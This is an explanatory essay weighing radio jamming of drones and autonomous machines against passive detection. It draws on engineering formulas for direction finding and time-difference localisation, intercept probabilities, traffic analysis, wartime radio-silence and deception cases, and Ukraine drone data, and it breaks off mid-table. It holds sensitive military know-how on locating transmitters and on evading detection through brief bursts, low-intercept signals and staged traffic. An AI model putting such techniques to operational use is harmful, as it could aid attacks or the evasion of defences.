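# Jamming autonomous machines into radio silence: the control gained and the detection lost

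## How radio links give machines away

Most uncrewed machines, from hobby quadcopters to military ground robots, depend on a link, the radio or cable connection that carries commands to the machine and data back. The standard electronic attack on a radio link is jamming, which means transmitting noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot make out the signal it needs. Shutting down the network that carries the link also cuts it. When the link fails, the machine follows its link-loss behaviour, a programmed response such as landing, returning, waiting or carrying on.

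The link also gives the machine away. Armies, police forces and airports find drones partly by receiving the drones' own transmissions, which is signals-based detection, and they learn about whoever is behind the drones from the same source. So jamming may have a cost that doesn't show up when the drone falls out of the sky. The argument for that cost has four steps:

1. A machine with a radio link transmits, at least some of the time.
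2. A receiver within range can detect those transmissions, and several receivers together can locate their source.
3. Jamming makes the link useless, or dangerous to use, so whoever builds or commands the machine has a reason to do without it.
4. A machine that stops transmitting disappears from every sensor that works by receiving its signals.

If all of that holds, a defender who jams gains some control over the machine and loses track of it. Radio engineers have measured how machines transmit, how their signals let others find them, and how they disappear when they go silent, almost always using drones with human pilots or attached test transmitters. The claim about jamming also depends on what people or software choose to do once a link is more trouble than it is worth, and physics does not determine that choice.

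### What the machines send and receive

How much a machine transmits depends largely on how much it needs a person. A remotely piloted machine needs someone to steer it from moment to moment. A supervised machine steers itself while a person sets the task, watches, and can approve or stop what it does. An autonomous machine works with nobody connected, using onboard autonomy, which is the ability to navigate, choose actions and finish a task without a link. The same aircraft can change category in flight. For example, a survey drone following preset waypoints is supervised while its operator watches the screen, but becomes autonomous when the link drops if it is programmed to carry on.

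| Traffic | Transmitter | On the air | Who needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | The operator's controller | Bursts of 0.5–5 milliseconds, hopping between channels | Piloted machines constantly, supervised ones now and then |
| Video | The machine | Tens of megahertz wide, on most of the time | Piloted machines, and supervised ones when a person has to look |
| Telemetry (position, battery, faults) | The machine | Small and regular | Piloted and supervised machines |
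| Position broadcasts | The machine | Short bursts, every second or so | No machine needs them to fly; regulators require them |
| Messages between machines | Each machine | Varies with the design | Groups that coordinate, including autonomous ones |

The figure for command bursts comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames*. The description of video comes from Brown (2026), in *Detecting unmanned aircraft, and finding the operator*. Brown is president of Berkeley Nucleonics, which sells receivers for this job, so the numbers in that note need checking against an independent source.

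Commands expose the operator's transmitter, while the video and telemetry that the machine sends back expose the machine. A drone that received commands but transmitted nothing would be under close human control and still be invisible to a radio sensor looking for the aircraft.

Autonomy and radio silence are separate properties. An autonomous drone may broadcast its position, coordinate with its neighbours and send pictures home when it finds something. A fibre-optic drone has no radio link, but a human pilot steers it the whole way through a thin glass cable that it unreels behind it.

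Position broadcasts are the easiest transmissions to use to locate a drone, because their purpose is to tell strangers where it is. US Remote ID rules require one message a second. Each message contains a serial number or session identifier, the position and altitude of both the drone and its controller, the drone's velocity, a time stamp and an emergency status (Bender, 2022, *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*). DJI, the Chinese manufacturer that dominates the consumer market, has its own version, DroneID. *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, from Ruhr University Bochum, reports that a team there reverse-engineered DroneID and found no encryption, so anyone with fairly simple equipment could read the positions of the drone and its pilot. Bender also noticed that when a user forced the main link into one frequency band, the identity broadcasts continued outside it.

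The broadcast is of little use against a hostile machine, since only operators who choose to comply leave it on. Brown suggests using it to rule out the aircraft that announce themselves, then looking closely at the rest. Brown reads US wiretap law as allowing a sensor to measure a transmission's frequency, timing and bearing, but generally not to decode its contents. That still leaves room for traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from who transmits, when, how much and to whom.

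### Jamming acts on receivers, detection on transmitters

A jammer interferes with receivers and leaves transmitters working. *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023), a US Department of the Army manual for soldiers who run jammers, describes disrupting the enemy's ability to receive signals by overcoming the receiver with a stronger transmission. A drone under jamming can therefore keep sending video to an operator whose commands no longer reach it, and a sensor can still detect that video signal. Blocking the video requires separately jamming the operator's receiver, which is in a different place.

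Whether jamming blocks a signal depends on the strength of the two at the receiver, and distance affects both. The manual gives the example of a tank company far from its command post. Jamming breaks the long, weak link to the command post, but the tanks are parked close together, so their crews can still talk to each other. A group of drones flying in formation has the same geometry. Jamming could plausibly cut them off from their operator while they continue to exchange messages, which would keep them detectable.

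Jamming may even make its target louder at first. The Department of the Army tells its own radio operators to keep transmitting when an enemy jams them, because the enemy will usually pause to check the effect, and a network that falls quiet confirms that the jamming worked. It also tells them to use reserve power to push through. Elsewhere the same manual tells operators to use the least power that gets the message across, since a signal that carries past its recipient helps the enemy find the sender. Put those together and it's clear how jamming makes a link dangerous as well as unreliable: the cure for jamming is more power, and more power makes direction finding easier. (This is doctrine for soldiers with radios. Software might follow a quite different rule.)

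Radio silence, also known as emission control, means deliberately stopping or limiting one's own transmissions to avoid detection. It doesn't restrict receiving, so a silent machine can still take in commands, satellite navigation signals and any broadcast within reach, and it can still be jammed. The Army manual sets five levels of emission control, with separate rules for each kind of transmitter at each level.

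A jammer can also give away the defender's position, because it is a transmitter, often a powerful one. The Department of the Army warns that excess power makes a jammer easier for the enemy to find and attack. One remedy is a follower jammer, which stays off until it detects a target signal. A jammer can also drown out signals that the defender's own sensors are collecting in the same band. The defender can then lose detection even if the machine's behavior doesn't change. In its manual, the Army therefore asks the people jamming and the people listening to coordinate closely.

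### From a faint signal to a position

Detection starts with received power. Dickerson, Masrur and colleagues (2026), in *NLOS-Aware TDOA-Based UAV Localization*, give the standard formulas for the power arriving from a drone and the noise it competes with. With a clear path they are

$$P_r = P_t\,G_t\,G_r\left(\frac{\lambda}{4\pi d}\right)^2, \qquad P_n = k_B T B$$

where $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $G_t$ and $G_r$ describe how far the two antennas concentrate energy, $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $d$ the distance. In the noise term, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature and $B$ the bandwidth the receiver takes in.

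A drone 5 km from a receiver might transmit 100 milliwatts at 2.4 GHz, with simple antennas at both ends ($G = 1$). Engineers measure power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the drone transmits 20 dBm. The signal loses 114 dB as it spreads over 5 km, so about −94 dBm arrives, which is less than a trillionth of a watt. Thermal noise in a 10 MHz receiver is −104 dBm at room temperature, and if the receiver has a noise figure of 5 dB, its own electronics raise the total to −99 dBm. The signal is therefore 5 dB above the noise, or roughly three times as strong.

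That is enough for detection, but the margin is small. Li and colleagues cite one signal-strength detector that was only 50% accurate at 6 dB, even without interference. Doubling the distance weakens the signal by another 6 dB, which puts the drone in the example slightly below the noise. A directional antenna recovers some of that loss, as does a detector that searches for the pattern of a known waveform. Buildings weaken the signal further. Brown allows 20 to 35 dB for urban clutter, and a loss of 25 dB reduces the example's 5 km distance to under 300 metres.

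Knowing that something is transmitting doesn't say where it is. Direction finding measures the bearing from which a transmission arrives. In the common interferometer design, two antennas stand a short distance $D$ apart, and a wave coming in at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead reaches one of them slightly after the other. The delay appears as a phase difference,

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{2\pi D \sin\theta}{\lambda},$$

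and the receiver solves for $\theta$. Wider spacing gives a finer angle, but beyond half a wavelength the phase wraps round and several bearings fit the same measurement, so practical systems combine several spacings. By Brown's formula a half-metre spacing at 2.44 GHz gives about 0.2 degrees when the signal is 20 dB above the noise. At the 5 dB of the example the same formula gives about 1.3 degrees, before any reflections. Brown's figures for working systems of this type are 1 to 3 degrees in the open and 5 to 15 in cities.

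A 2-degree error in the bearing at 5 km puts the drone about 175 metres to one side of its true position. A single bearing also gives no distance. The Army calls one measurement a line of bearing and the point where two lines cross a cut. Three or more lines give a fix, and in practice they enclose a small triangle. One sensor can take all the bearings by moving between measurements, as long as the transmitter keeps transmitting.

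The layout of the sites matters about as much as the quality of the equipment. Brown calculates that two bearings taken from 2 km away, each with a 3-degree error, locate a transmitter to within about 124 metres half the time if they cross at a right angle, and 247 metres if they cross at 25 degrees. By the Department of the Army's rule of thumb, a network can locate transmitters out to a depth equal to the distance between its two outermost sites, so finding a drone 5 km out means placing those sites 5 km apart.

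Timing offers another route. Several sensors with synchronised clocks record when the same piece of signal reached each of them. Nobody knows when the drone sent it, so one arrival time on its own is useless. Subtract two arrival times and the unknown moment of sending cancels:

$$c\,(t_1 - t_2) = d_1 - d_2$$

On a map, the points with a given difference in distance to two sensors form a hyperbola, and the drone is somewhere on it. A third sensor gives another hyperbola, and the drone is where the two cross. A radio signal travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds puts the difference in distance off by 30 metres.

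Dickerson and colleagues used four GPS-synchronised sensors on towers to track a drone carrying a test transmitter through five flights at heights of 40 to 100 metres. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) puts the working radius of this sensor model at roughly 2 km. In the five flights, the median error ranged from 33 metres on the best to 117 on the worst, and between 8% and 31% of attempts on each flight produced no position. Bandwidth and altitude affected the error somewhat, but line of sight mattered far more. The median error was 33 metres when three sensors had line of sight to the drone, 96 metres with two and 510 metres with one.

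The position errors arise because a signal that has to get round or through trees and buildings arrives late, and the system treats the delay as extra distance. Averaging doesn't help, because the error is always in the same direction. With three clear sensors, the theoretical limit from noise alone was under a metre, but the measured errors stayed at tens of metres. Discarding implausible positions cut the 90th-percentile error from 850 metres to 99, but it removed nearly half the fixes. Smoothing the track made almost no further improvement.

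The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers knew the waveform and the drone's altitude, and the transmitter put out over a watt, more than ten times the power in the worked example. They calculate that if the altitude were unknown, as it would be for a hostile drone, this layout could estimate height only to within about a kilometre. The method does work on ordinary products. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes a separate experiment that located a commercial DJI drone from its own 2.4 GHz control signals.

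### Why short bursts get missed

All of this assumes that the receiver is on the right frequency when the drone transmits. *Mode Selection in Cognitive Radar Networks* (2023) treats interception as a matter of overlap in time and frequency. Overlap in time is certain if the target transmits constantly, and overlap in frequency is certain if the receiver covers every frequency the target uses. With cheap scanning receivers, neither is certain, because they step through a band one slice at a time while the drone's signals come and go.

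Suppose a scanner is on the right slice 1.5% of the time and a drone sends short, separate bursts. If each burst is an independent draw with chance $p$, the number of bursts needed for a 90% chance of catching at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and for $p = 0.015$ that comes to about 150. At one burst every 0.6 seconds, the scanner needs 90 seconds. Brown reaches nearly the same result, 89 seconds, for a scanner that covers the 2.4 GHz band in 84 steps of 1 MHz, spending a millisecond on each. At 15 metres a second a drone covers 1.3 km in that time. A receiver that takes in the whole band at once catches the first burst.

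Brown's example is meant to describe DJI's identity broadcast, and its figures are worth checking because Brown's company sells receivers that take in the whole band at once. Li and colleagues report bursts of 572 or 643 microseconds, which agrees with Brown's 645. They report average intervals from 0.6 to 3 seconds. Brown used the short end of that range, which favours the scanner; at 3 seconds the wait would be seven and a half minutes.

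But they also measure the burst as about 9 MHz wide. Brown's arithmetic assumes that only one of the scanner's 84 steps would catch the burst, but a 9 MHz burst would spill into about nine. With nine steps, the chance per burst rises to around 11%, and the wait at 0.6-second intervals falls to something like 12 seconds. The scanner would pick up only a sliver of the burst, too little to decode but enough to detect that something was there. So the 90-second figure is right for narrow bursts but too long for the broadcast it is supposed to describe.

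How rarely a machine transmits matters more than how briefly. Brown lists an ordinary consumer control link as making about 111 hops a second, each lasting about 3 milliseconds. By the same formula, the poor scanner catches one of those hops within about half a second. Using average numbers, it would take two and a half hours to catch a machine that sent one narrow, sub-millisecond status report a minute. Designers can also make a signal weak, spread out or narrowly aimed (a low-probability-of-intercept signal). A machine can therefore be quiet enough to evade cheap equipment well before it is completely silent.

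### Hearing a controller is not finding a drone

A piloted drone and its controller transmit from different places, so a sensor may receive only one of them. The aircraft is usually easier to detect because it is up in clear air, while the controller is at chest height behind whatever is in the street. Brown estimates that a sensor able to detect the aircraft at 20 km would detect the controller at 1.4 km through urban clutter. The standard free-space formula gives a similar range for the aircraft (22 km), but the controller's range depends heavily on how much clutter one assumes. Brown also lists cases where the controller is easier to detect, such as when the control link uses a lower frequency than the video or the video is switched off.

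Li and colleagues point out that an adversary can turn off a drone's video transmission, so they consider the control signals more dependable for detection. But the control signals come from the controller. A defender who detects only these signals may know that someone is operating a controller without knowing where the aircraft is, or whether there is one.

Detectors can mistake a controller on its own for a linked drone. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, recorded three commercial drones in three conditions: with nothing switched on, with only the controller on, and with the controller and aircraft linked. They trained a detector on the first and last conditions only, to mimic evaluations that compare drones with background radio noise. It confirmed 59 of 60 recordings of linked drones and rejected all 20 background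 recordings, for a balanced accuracy (the average of those two success rates) of 0.992. But it also reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 recordings where only the controller was on.

Training the detector on such recordings helped, but with an ordinary threshold it still raised a false alarm on 35% of controller-only scans while confirming 90% of the real drones. A stricter rule reduced false alarms to 5%, but the detector then confirmed only 40% of the real drones and left 42% of all scans undecided. Results differed greatly between drone models. For the Hubsan H501S and the DJI Mavic Mini together, the detector confirmed 97.5% of real drones with 2.5% false alarms, without needing the stricter rule. The DJI Phantom 3 caused most of the problems, probably because its controller and the pilot's phone already fill the frequencies where the aircraft would show up.

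Recordings of three models, made indoors at about 2 metres, can't show how often this confusion occurs in the field. Weak signals don't explain it, though, because all the signals are strong at that distance. The confusion should also occur in the other direction, although Upadhyay and colleagues tested only with the aircraft off. An airborne drone that receives commands but sends nothing back would produce much the same recording as a controller on a table, so a detector trained to dismiss the controller would dismiss the drone too.

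Radio detection also has limited coverage. Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of Aerial Threats*, note that a sensor must be near the drone and its controller with a decent signal path to them, that one antenna cannot determine a position, and that the method may fail when a drone flies autonomously with no active link. ITU's *Comparison of Time-Difference-of-Arrival and Angle-of-Arrival Methods of signal geolocation* states that no fixed system can realistically detect all signal activity across a metropolitan area. Brown says radio sensors cannot detect a drone that uses the mobile phone network, even while it transmits, presumably because its signals resemble those of an ordinary handset. He recommends radar, which doesn't depend on the link.

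A lost signal is hard to interpret. When radio sensors lose a drone just after a jammer starts up, the drone may have stopped transmitting, passed behind a warehouse, or switched to the phone network. The jammer may also be drowning out the drone's signal at the sensor.

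## The case for listening instead of jamming

A defender who is listening to a machine can switch to jamming within seconds, but may not be able to switch back, because by then the adversary may have changed frequency, moved to another kind of link or stopped using links altogether. The case for leaving an adversary's links alone rests mostly on this asymmetry. How much it matters depends on the value of the signals, which reveal more than the machine's position.

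### What signals reveal besides a position

Drone makers use different bandwidths, timings and hopping patterns, so a receiver that recognises a signal can often identify the model. The defender then knows roughly how far the machine can fly and what it can carry. The controller's signals, or an identity broadcast like DJI's, also lead to the pilot, who may matter more than the drone because finding the pilot stops later flights as well as the current one.

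A signal can sometimes identify the transmitter that sent it. During the Second World War the US Navy recorded German submarines' transmissions and measured every dot, dash and space, because each radio operator keyed Morse in a recognisable way. It also photographed signals at high speed to analyse the transmitter's power supply. The Navy's internal history, *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, describes both methods. The second should carry over to uncrewed machines better than the first, because software doesn't key by hand but individual transmitters still differ slightly.

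Message content is the least dependable thing a listener can get, since good encryption hides it completely, but traffic analysis still works. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013) compares it to studying envelopes, whose addresses and date stamps can suggest that someone is seriously ill before anyone opens a letter. By one estimate cited there, traffic analysis located 50 to 60% of the German divisions and other groupings on the British front in 1917 and 1918. Military radio networks tend to follow the chain of command, with a division's station controlling those of its regiments, so a chart of who talks to whom comes close to showing how the army is organized.

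Changes in radio traffic can also warn of an attack. In October 1967 a US Army listening unit in Vietnam's western highlands noticed a new North Vietnamese command station that communicated with Hanoi, operated at night when other stations were off the air, and had just moved 77 km. Other North Vietnamese units were regrouping. These forces normally scouted an area before attacking it, and on 23 October the scouting began. The listeners forecast an attack, probably near Dak To between 30 October and 4 November. The US then disrupted much of the plan by launching air strikes and landing two battalions on hilltops, although the battle lasted until late November. The North Vietnamese had been changing callsigns, frequencies and schedules every day and transmitting at low power. But they also sent some messages uncoded, so the listeners didn't rely on traffic analysis alone.

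### A network of five transmitters

Suppose a defender picks up five encrypted transmitters, A to E, and logs who calls whom for four days.

| Pair | Calls a day, days 1–3 | Calls on day 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 24 | 24 |
| A and C | 24 | 24 |
| A and D | 24 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 24 |
| A and E | 2 | 9 |
| The other five pairs | 0 | 0 |

Only four of the ten possible pairs among the five transmitters exchange messages in the first three days, and A belongs to all four. Once an hour, A calls B, C and D in quick succession and gets a short answer from each. That looks like a controller with three machines, and A is the most important station by volume of traffic.

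E makes just two calls a day, at irregular times. Each time, A begins its round of calls within two minutes. Since the rounds come once an hour, the chance that one happens to begin within two minutes of a given call is 2/60, or 1/30. Over six calls in three days, the chance of that happening every time by accident is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^6 \approx \frac{1}{729{,}000{,}000}.$$

So A is almost certainly reacting to E. (If E called at fixed times, the match would prove nothing, because both stations could be following the same timetable.) E could be a commander or a scout, with A passing on its orders or sightings, and we can't tell which from the log. Bearings can help. If they place E 30 km behind the others, where a scout would see nothing useful, then E, the quietest of the five, is probably in command.

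On the fourth day, D stops answering A and starts answering C, while E's calls rise from two to nine. The defender can infer, without decrypting any messages, that D has a new controller and that something is probably about to happen. If the defender had jammed A on the first day, B, C and D might have lost their controller, which would have been a real gain. But the defender might never have noticed E, and would have had no normal days to compare with the fourth.

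*Net Reconstruction*, an article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains that this kind of analysis is possible because an organisation that wants planned, coordinated action has to communicate quickly. The organisation can disguise the pattern of its communications with dummy messages, or by sending at a constant rate whether or not it has anything to report. Both methods put more signals on the air, which makes direction finding easier.

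### Listeners and jammers in the US Army

An undated US Army training text, *Disadvantages of Jamming*, lists loss of intelligence as the first reason not to jam, because nobody can intercept traffic on a radio net that jamming has made unusable. The other reasons listed are compromise of a future jamming effort, loss of tactical surprise, and retaliation, although the text mentions five reasons in total. It doesn't explain how jamming compromises a future effort, but presumably transmitting reveals which frequencies the jammer can reach, and the target prepares alternatives.

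The text is weaker support for listening than it looks. It explains why "the enemy" might refrain from jamming American radios, but it doesn't tell American jammers to hold back, and nothing in it suggests that the first reason listed is the most important. It also describes a way to combine jamming with listening, which is to jam some of the nets and intercept the important traffic that has to move to the others.

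Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported in *Army Wrestles With SIGINT vs. EW* (2018) that Russian forces in Ukraine used jamming to drive Ukrainian troops off military radios and onto personal mobile phones, which were easier to exploit. Jamming can therefore increase what a listener collects, if the target has a less secure link to fall back on and a strong enough need to communicate that it will use it. A machine that can finish its task alone may not need to communicate. The article adds that the tactic is difficult even against people.

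Its main subject is a fight inside the US Army over the Terrestrial Layer Intelligence System, a programme meant to put listening and jamming equipment on the same platform. It began as a pure listening system and then absorbed a separate jamming project. Electronic warfare officers had heard rumours that the more powerful intelligence branch would save money by cutting the jammers. Colonel Jeffrey Church, the Army's most senior electronic warfare officer until he retired in 2017, predicted that the intelligence branch would take over the jamming specialty and crush it. Major General Robert Walters, who commanded the Army's intelligence center, saw a natural partnership in which listeners would find the weak links in an enemy network and jammers would attack them.

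Both could be right, since the partnership works until someone has to decide whether to turn the jammer on. Sharing a vehicle also creates a physical problem, because a jammer attracts missiles and artillery. The combined unit has to either keep moving, which interrupts the listening, or risk losing both capabilities to one hit. The dispute was at least as much about budgets and careers as about knowledge, though, and Breaking Defense reports it largely from the jammers' side. Nobody quoted there gives a figure for how much intelligence is lost by jamming, or how many lives are lost by holding back. Armies do have formal rules for weighing the two, called intelligence gain/loss.

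### U-boats had to report what they found

German submarines, or U-boats, transmitted because Admiral Karl Dönitz coordinated their attacks by radio from headquarters ashore. He spread them across the likely route of an Allied convoy and gathered them into a pack when one boat found it. That boat reported the sighting, and the shore station repeated the message so the others would hear it. Headquarters could then order the first boat to send beacon signals for the rest to steer by. Dönitz maintained that short code signals would prevent precise direction finding, according to an account from the Naval Submarine League.

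He was partly right about precision. The Allies had seven high-frequency direction-finding stations in the Atlantic area in January 1941 and more than forty by the end of the war, but their fixes stayed rough. *Accuracy Studies of High Frequency Direction Finding Fixes*, a US Navy study of April 1943 to April 1945, compares the fixes with known U-boat positions. Stations obtained a fix on 76% of the transmissions that gave a U-boat's position. The median error was 82 miles, so half the time the U-boat was outside a circle of about 21,000 square miles centered on the fix.

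A rough fix was good enough to route a convoy around danger or to tell an aircraft where to start searching. On 10 August 1943 the German submarine command warned its boats of this. It put the error at 50 to 60 miles, which overstated Allied accuracy, and said that aircraft radar compensated for it. Closer in, escort ships used their own direction finders. Syrett's *Failure at Sea* describes how U-845 sighted a convoy on the afternoon of 10 March 1944 and reported it by radio. The Canadian destroyer *St. Laurent* took a bearing on the transmission, then hunted down and sank the U-boat with two other warships.

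That sinking belongs to a campaign from 10 February to 22 March 1944 in which, by Syrett's count, the Germans lost ten U-boats and sank four warships and a tanker. Direction finding does not deserve credit for most of the U-boat losses. Syrett's narrative describes eleven U-boat sinkings, one more than the count, and only U-845's begins with a bearing on the U-boat's own signal. Sonar, radar and patrols found most of the others, and the Allies often knew where to patrol because they had been reading German orders since December 1942. Bauer (2004), in *HF/DF An Allied Weapon against German U-Boats 1939-1945*, estimates that direction finding contributed directly or indirectly to 24% of all U-boat losses, but acknowledges that some sources put the figure much lower. A defender facing sound modern encryption would have a good deal less information than the Allies had, because it would get bearings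 and traffic patterns but no decoded orders.

The case does show how hard it was to stop transmitting. German headquarters understood the danger and spent 1943 trying to reduce it. In January it issued a list of points for captains to consider before sending anything. In June it ordered one group of boats and another submarine, U-488, to refuel in radio silence, allowing a beacon only if they had searched for two days without meeting. By August it was restricting the use of some receivers, for fear that even those gave off a detectable signal. Yet U-845 still radioed its convoy sighting the following March, because the rest of the pack could not act on a report it had not received.

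U-boats had to transmit to coordinate, but the Germans came close to a way of doing so without being located. In August 1944 they began testing Kurier, a device that sent about ten letters in a burst lasting a fraction of a second. No Allied station ever got a bearing on one of these bursts. According to the Navy's history, Kurier in regular service would have made the direction finders useless until engineers built something to counter it.

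### The carriers that went silent before Pearl Harbor

The Japanese carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 sent no radio messages on the way. *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) reconstructs the plan from captured records, interviews and messages that the US Navy decoded after the war. In mid-November, crews disabled their transmitters by removing fuses or slipping paper between the contacts of the Morse keys. Six carriers and their escorts left the Kuril Islands on 26 November. Tokyo sent them orders, weather reports and intelligence by broadcasting each message several times on several frequencies, and no ship acknowledged receipt. The ships signalled each other with flags by day and narrow-beam lamps by night.

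Japanese commanders chose radio silence without being jammed, because they respected American and British listeners and had learned from a recent incident. In July 1941, a carrier near Formosa (now Taiwan) broke radio silence to send urgent messages, and a British station in Hong Kong located it and a second carrier. A Japanese team aboard one of the two then intercepted the British report. According to a Japanese officer, the navy learned from this that the British could follow its ships without reading its codes. This complicates the case for listening, because an adversary who discovers the listener also has a reason to go quiet.

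The Japanese also worried that a sudden silence would be a clue, so they faked the missing traffic. Some of the ships' regular radio operators stayed ashore at naval bases in Japan and transmitted under the carriers' old callsigns in their own familiar keying. American direction finders in the Philippines took bearings that pointed to Japan. On 27 November the US Pacific Fleet's intelligence summary placed the carriers in home waters, although they had been at sea for a day and were about a thousand miles to the northeast.

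By 2 December the summary had no information on the carriers, and the analysts were uneasy but not alarmed. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, later counted seven similar periods of uncertainty in the previous six months. For years Japanese exercises had kept the main fleet at home waiting for the Americans, so the carriers' silence suggested they were in port. Hanyok thinks the Americans intercepted at most a dozen deceptive transmissions, and that so few may have helped Japan by giving analysts just enough to confirm what they already believed.

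A similar inference proved correct in November 1970, when US forces raided Son Tay, a prison camp in North Vietnam. During the raid, the Pentagon received word of a possible threat from enemy fighters. The NSA's representative insisted that there were none, because analysts had worked out where every North Vietnamese pilot qualified to fly at night was sleeping and had heard no activity from those airfields. These analysts knew which pilots and airfields had to be quiet for their conclusion to hold, whereas those in 1941 had no aerial reconnaissance, agents or useful newspapers to check the radio picture against.

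*A New View of Pearl Harbor* blames a shortage of codebreaking resources rather than Japanese silence or deception. The two explanations are more compatible than that suggests. Direction finders cannot locate a silent fleet, but Tokyo was still transmitting to it, and one broadcast ordered it to a waiting point northwest of Hawaii. By Hanyok's account, American codebreakers had recovered only about a tenth of the main naval code. Listeners in Hawaii noticed the repeated broadcasts but thought they were meant to disguise the volume of traffic. So when machines go silent, their commander's transmitter may still be worth listening to, provided the commander uses radio and the listener can learn something from the signals.

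The carriers also show that coordination doesn't always require radio transmissions. They had a fixed plan, a fixed target and neighbours usually less than a kilometre away. The U-boats were scattered over hundreds of miles, searching for a target whose position none of them knew. Emissions are hard to avoid when members of a group can't see each other and have to react together to what one of them finds.

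### When the knowledge is late, ignored or false

Listening doesn't stop anything by itself. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994) argues that the value of even the famous decoded German messages of the Second World War depended on their timeliness, their reliability and whether commanders appreciated them. In 1940 British traffic analysts saw signs, some two weeks ahead, that German warships were heading into the North Sea. The Admiralty dismissed the reports as unproven and didn't warn the aircraft carrier *Glorious*, which two German battle cruisers then surprised and sank.

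On the morning of the Battle of Jutland in 1916, a British staff officer had seen a report placing the callsign DK in port and asked the analysts what DK meant. They said it was the personal callsign of the German commander, Admiral Scheer. The officer left without asking anything else, so he did not learn that Scheer used a different callsign when he was at sea, as he was that morning. The analysts knew about the second callsign. Borrmann and colleagues present both cases as good analysis that others misused, as one might expect from a history published by the NSA, but who was at fault made little difference to the fleet.

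Even prompt action on an intercepted signal can go wrong. On 19 February 1944 British warships located a radio signal fifteen miles away and steamed towards it. Forty minutes later a U-boat torpedoed one of them, HMS *Woodpecker*.

A defender may not have time to act on what it learns by listening to a drone. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 5 km in about five and a half minutes. If it is already heading for its target, and the defender has no gun, interceptor or shelter to use in that time, knowing the drone's model and its pilot's position won't save the target, but jamming might. The case for listening is much stronger against a network that the defender can watch for days, before it attacks or between attacks.

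Staged signals are a separate problem, because they can leave a listener worse off than someone who hears nothing. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a realistic radio network opposite the Pas-de-Calais for an army that didn't exist. The deception worked partly because the Germans relied heavily on traffic analysis and were good at it. They did detect a similar Soviet deception, in which an army moving to Stalingrad left radio operators behind to keep up its usual traffic. One operator who had gone with the army transmitted from the new position, and a German listener recognised the keying.

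Machines might make this kind of deception cheaper, because a few inexpensive transmitters replaying recorded traffic could imitate a group of drones that has moved elsewhere in radio silence. The listener's best protection is a second source that doesn't depend on the same signals, which American intelligence lacked in 1941.

### Crews and machines

All of these cases involve people, and their behavior was part of what gave them away. Operators chatted, kept their keying habits and reused old callsigns. The North Vietnamese regularly switched to a simplified signals plan just before combat. Software needn't do any of that. It may have regularities of its own, such as fixed message lengths or retry times, but a defender can't learn from the wartime record how revealing those would be.

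The need to share information carries over better to autonomous machines, because it comes from the task. Like an autonomous machine, a U-boat could navigate, choose a target and attack without a radio link, and once a pack had assembled Dönitz left each captain to act alone. The boats kept transmitting because headquarters wanted many of them in the same place. Machines designed to search widely and attack together would face the same pressure to transmit, unless they had a less detectable way to communicate. A single machine sent to a fixed target would have as little need to transmit as the carriers did.

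## The case for cutting the links

German submarine captains knew that a radio message could get them sunk, but they still reported convoys because a pack couldn't assemble without the report. If the Allies had been able to block those reports, they could have kept packs from assembling without sinking any boats. The same reasoning supports cutting an adversary's links, since commanders who accept the risk of transmitting probably need what the link gives them and should be less effective without it.

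Nearly all the measurements of how much jamming impairs machines come from the war in Ukraine. People fly most of the drones there, so the figures mainly show what happens when a pilot loses contact with a drone. They are weaker evidence about machines that lose contact with each other.

### What goes when the link goes

A link lets a commander change a machine's task after launch, or take over the part that people do better. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, can fly parts of its route by itself, and such routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. But an operator steers the final approach mostly by hand, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that follows the war to the end of 2024. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away.

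Links also let one machine use what another has seen. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes how Russian reconnaissance drones watch for Ukrainian guns to fire, then direct Lancets onto them. A Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target. The reconnaissance drone stays to check whether the gun is destroyed. Without the link, the Lancet would have to find the gun itself, and nobody would know whether to send another. Ukraine's interceptor drones also depend on links, because radars tell their crews where to look. Molloy writes that the interceptors' effectiveness drops sharply without that information, since operators struggle to find targets at long range in darkness or fog.

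In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced wider use of remote control for the same interceptors, letting pilots fly them from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. These links could concentrate force by letting a few good pilots defend whichever city is under attack. But those pilots could all lose their drones at once if Russia cut the network connecting them to the drones.

Errors and outdated software are harder to fix without a link. CSIS reports that target-recognition software needs frequent retraining because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Jamming a drone in flight doesn't prevent these updates, because crews can load new software on the ground and a fifteen-minute mission is too short to need one. But a machine that stayed out for weeks would keep making the same mistakes until somebody reached it.

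A jammer affects every receiver within range on the frequencies it covers, whereas shooting down a drone stops only that drone. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that pilots steer through video goggles. No infantry took part, but people steered every machine. Effective jamming across the area could have stopped the whole attack.

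### A hundred flights over the Donbas

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, counted how often jamming stopped one FPV team. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with the team for six months in 2024 and 2025. Its drones used cheap analogue radio links and carried up to 1.5 kg of explosive. Out of every hundred flights, the results were roughly these:

| Outcome | Flights |
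| --- | --- |
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43 |
| Brought down by enemy jamming | 31 |
| Hit the target but failed to explode | About 10 |
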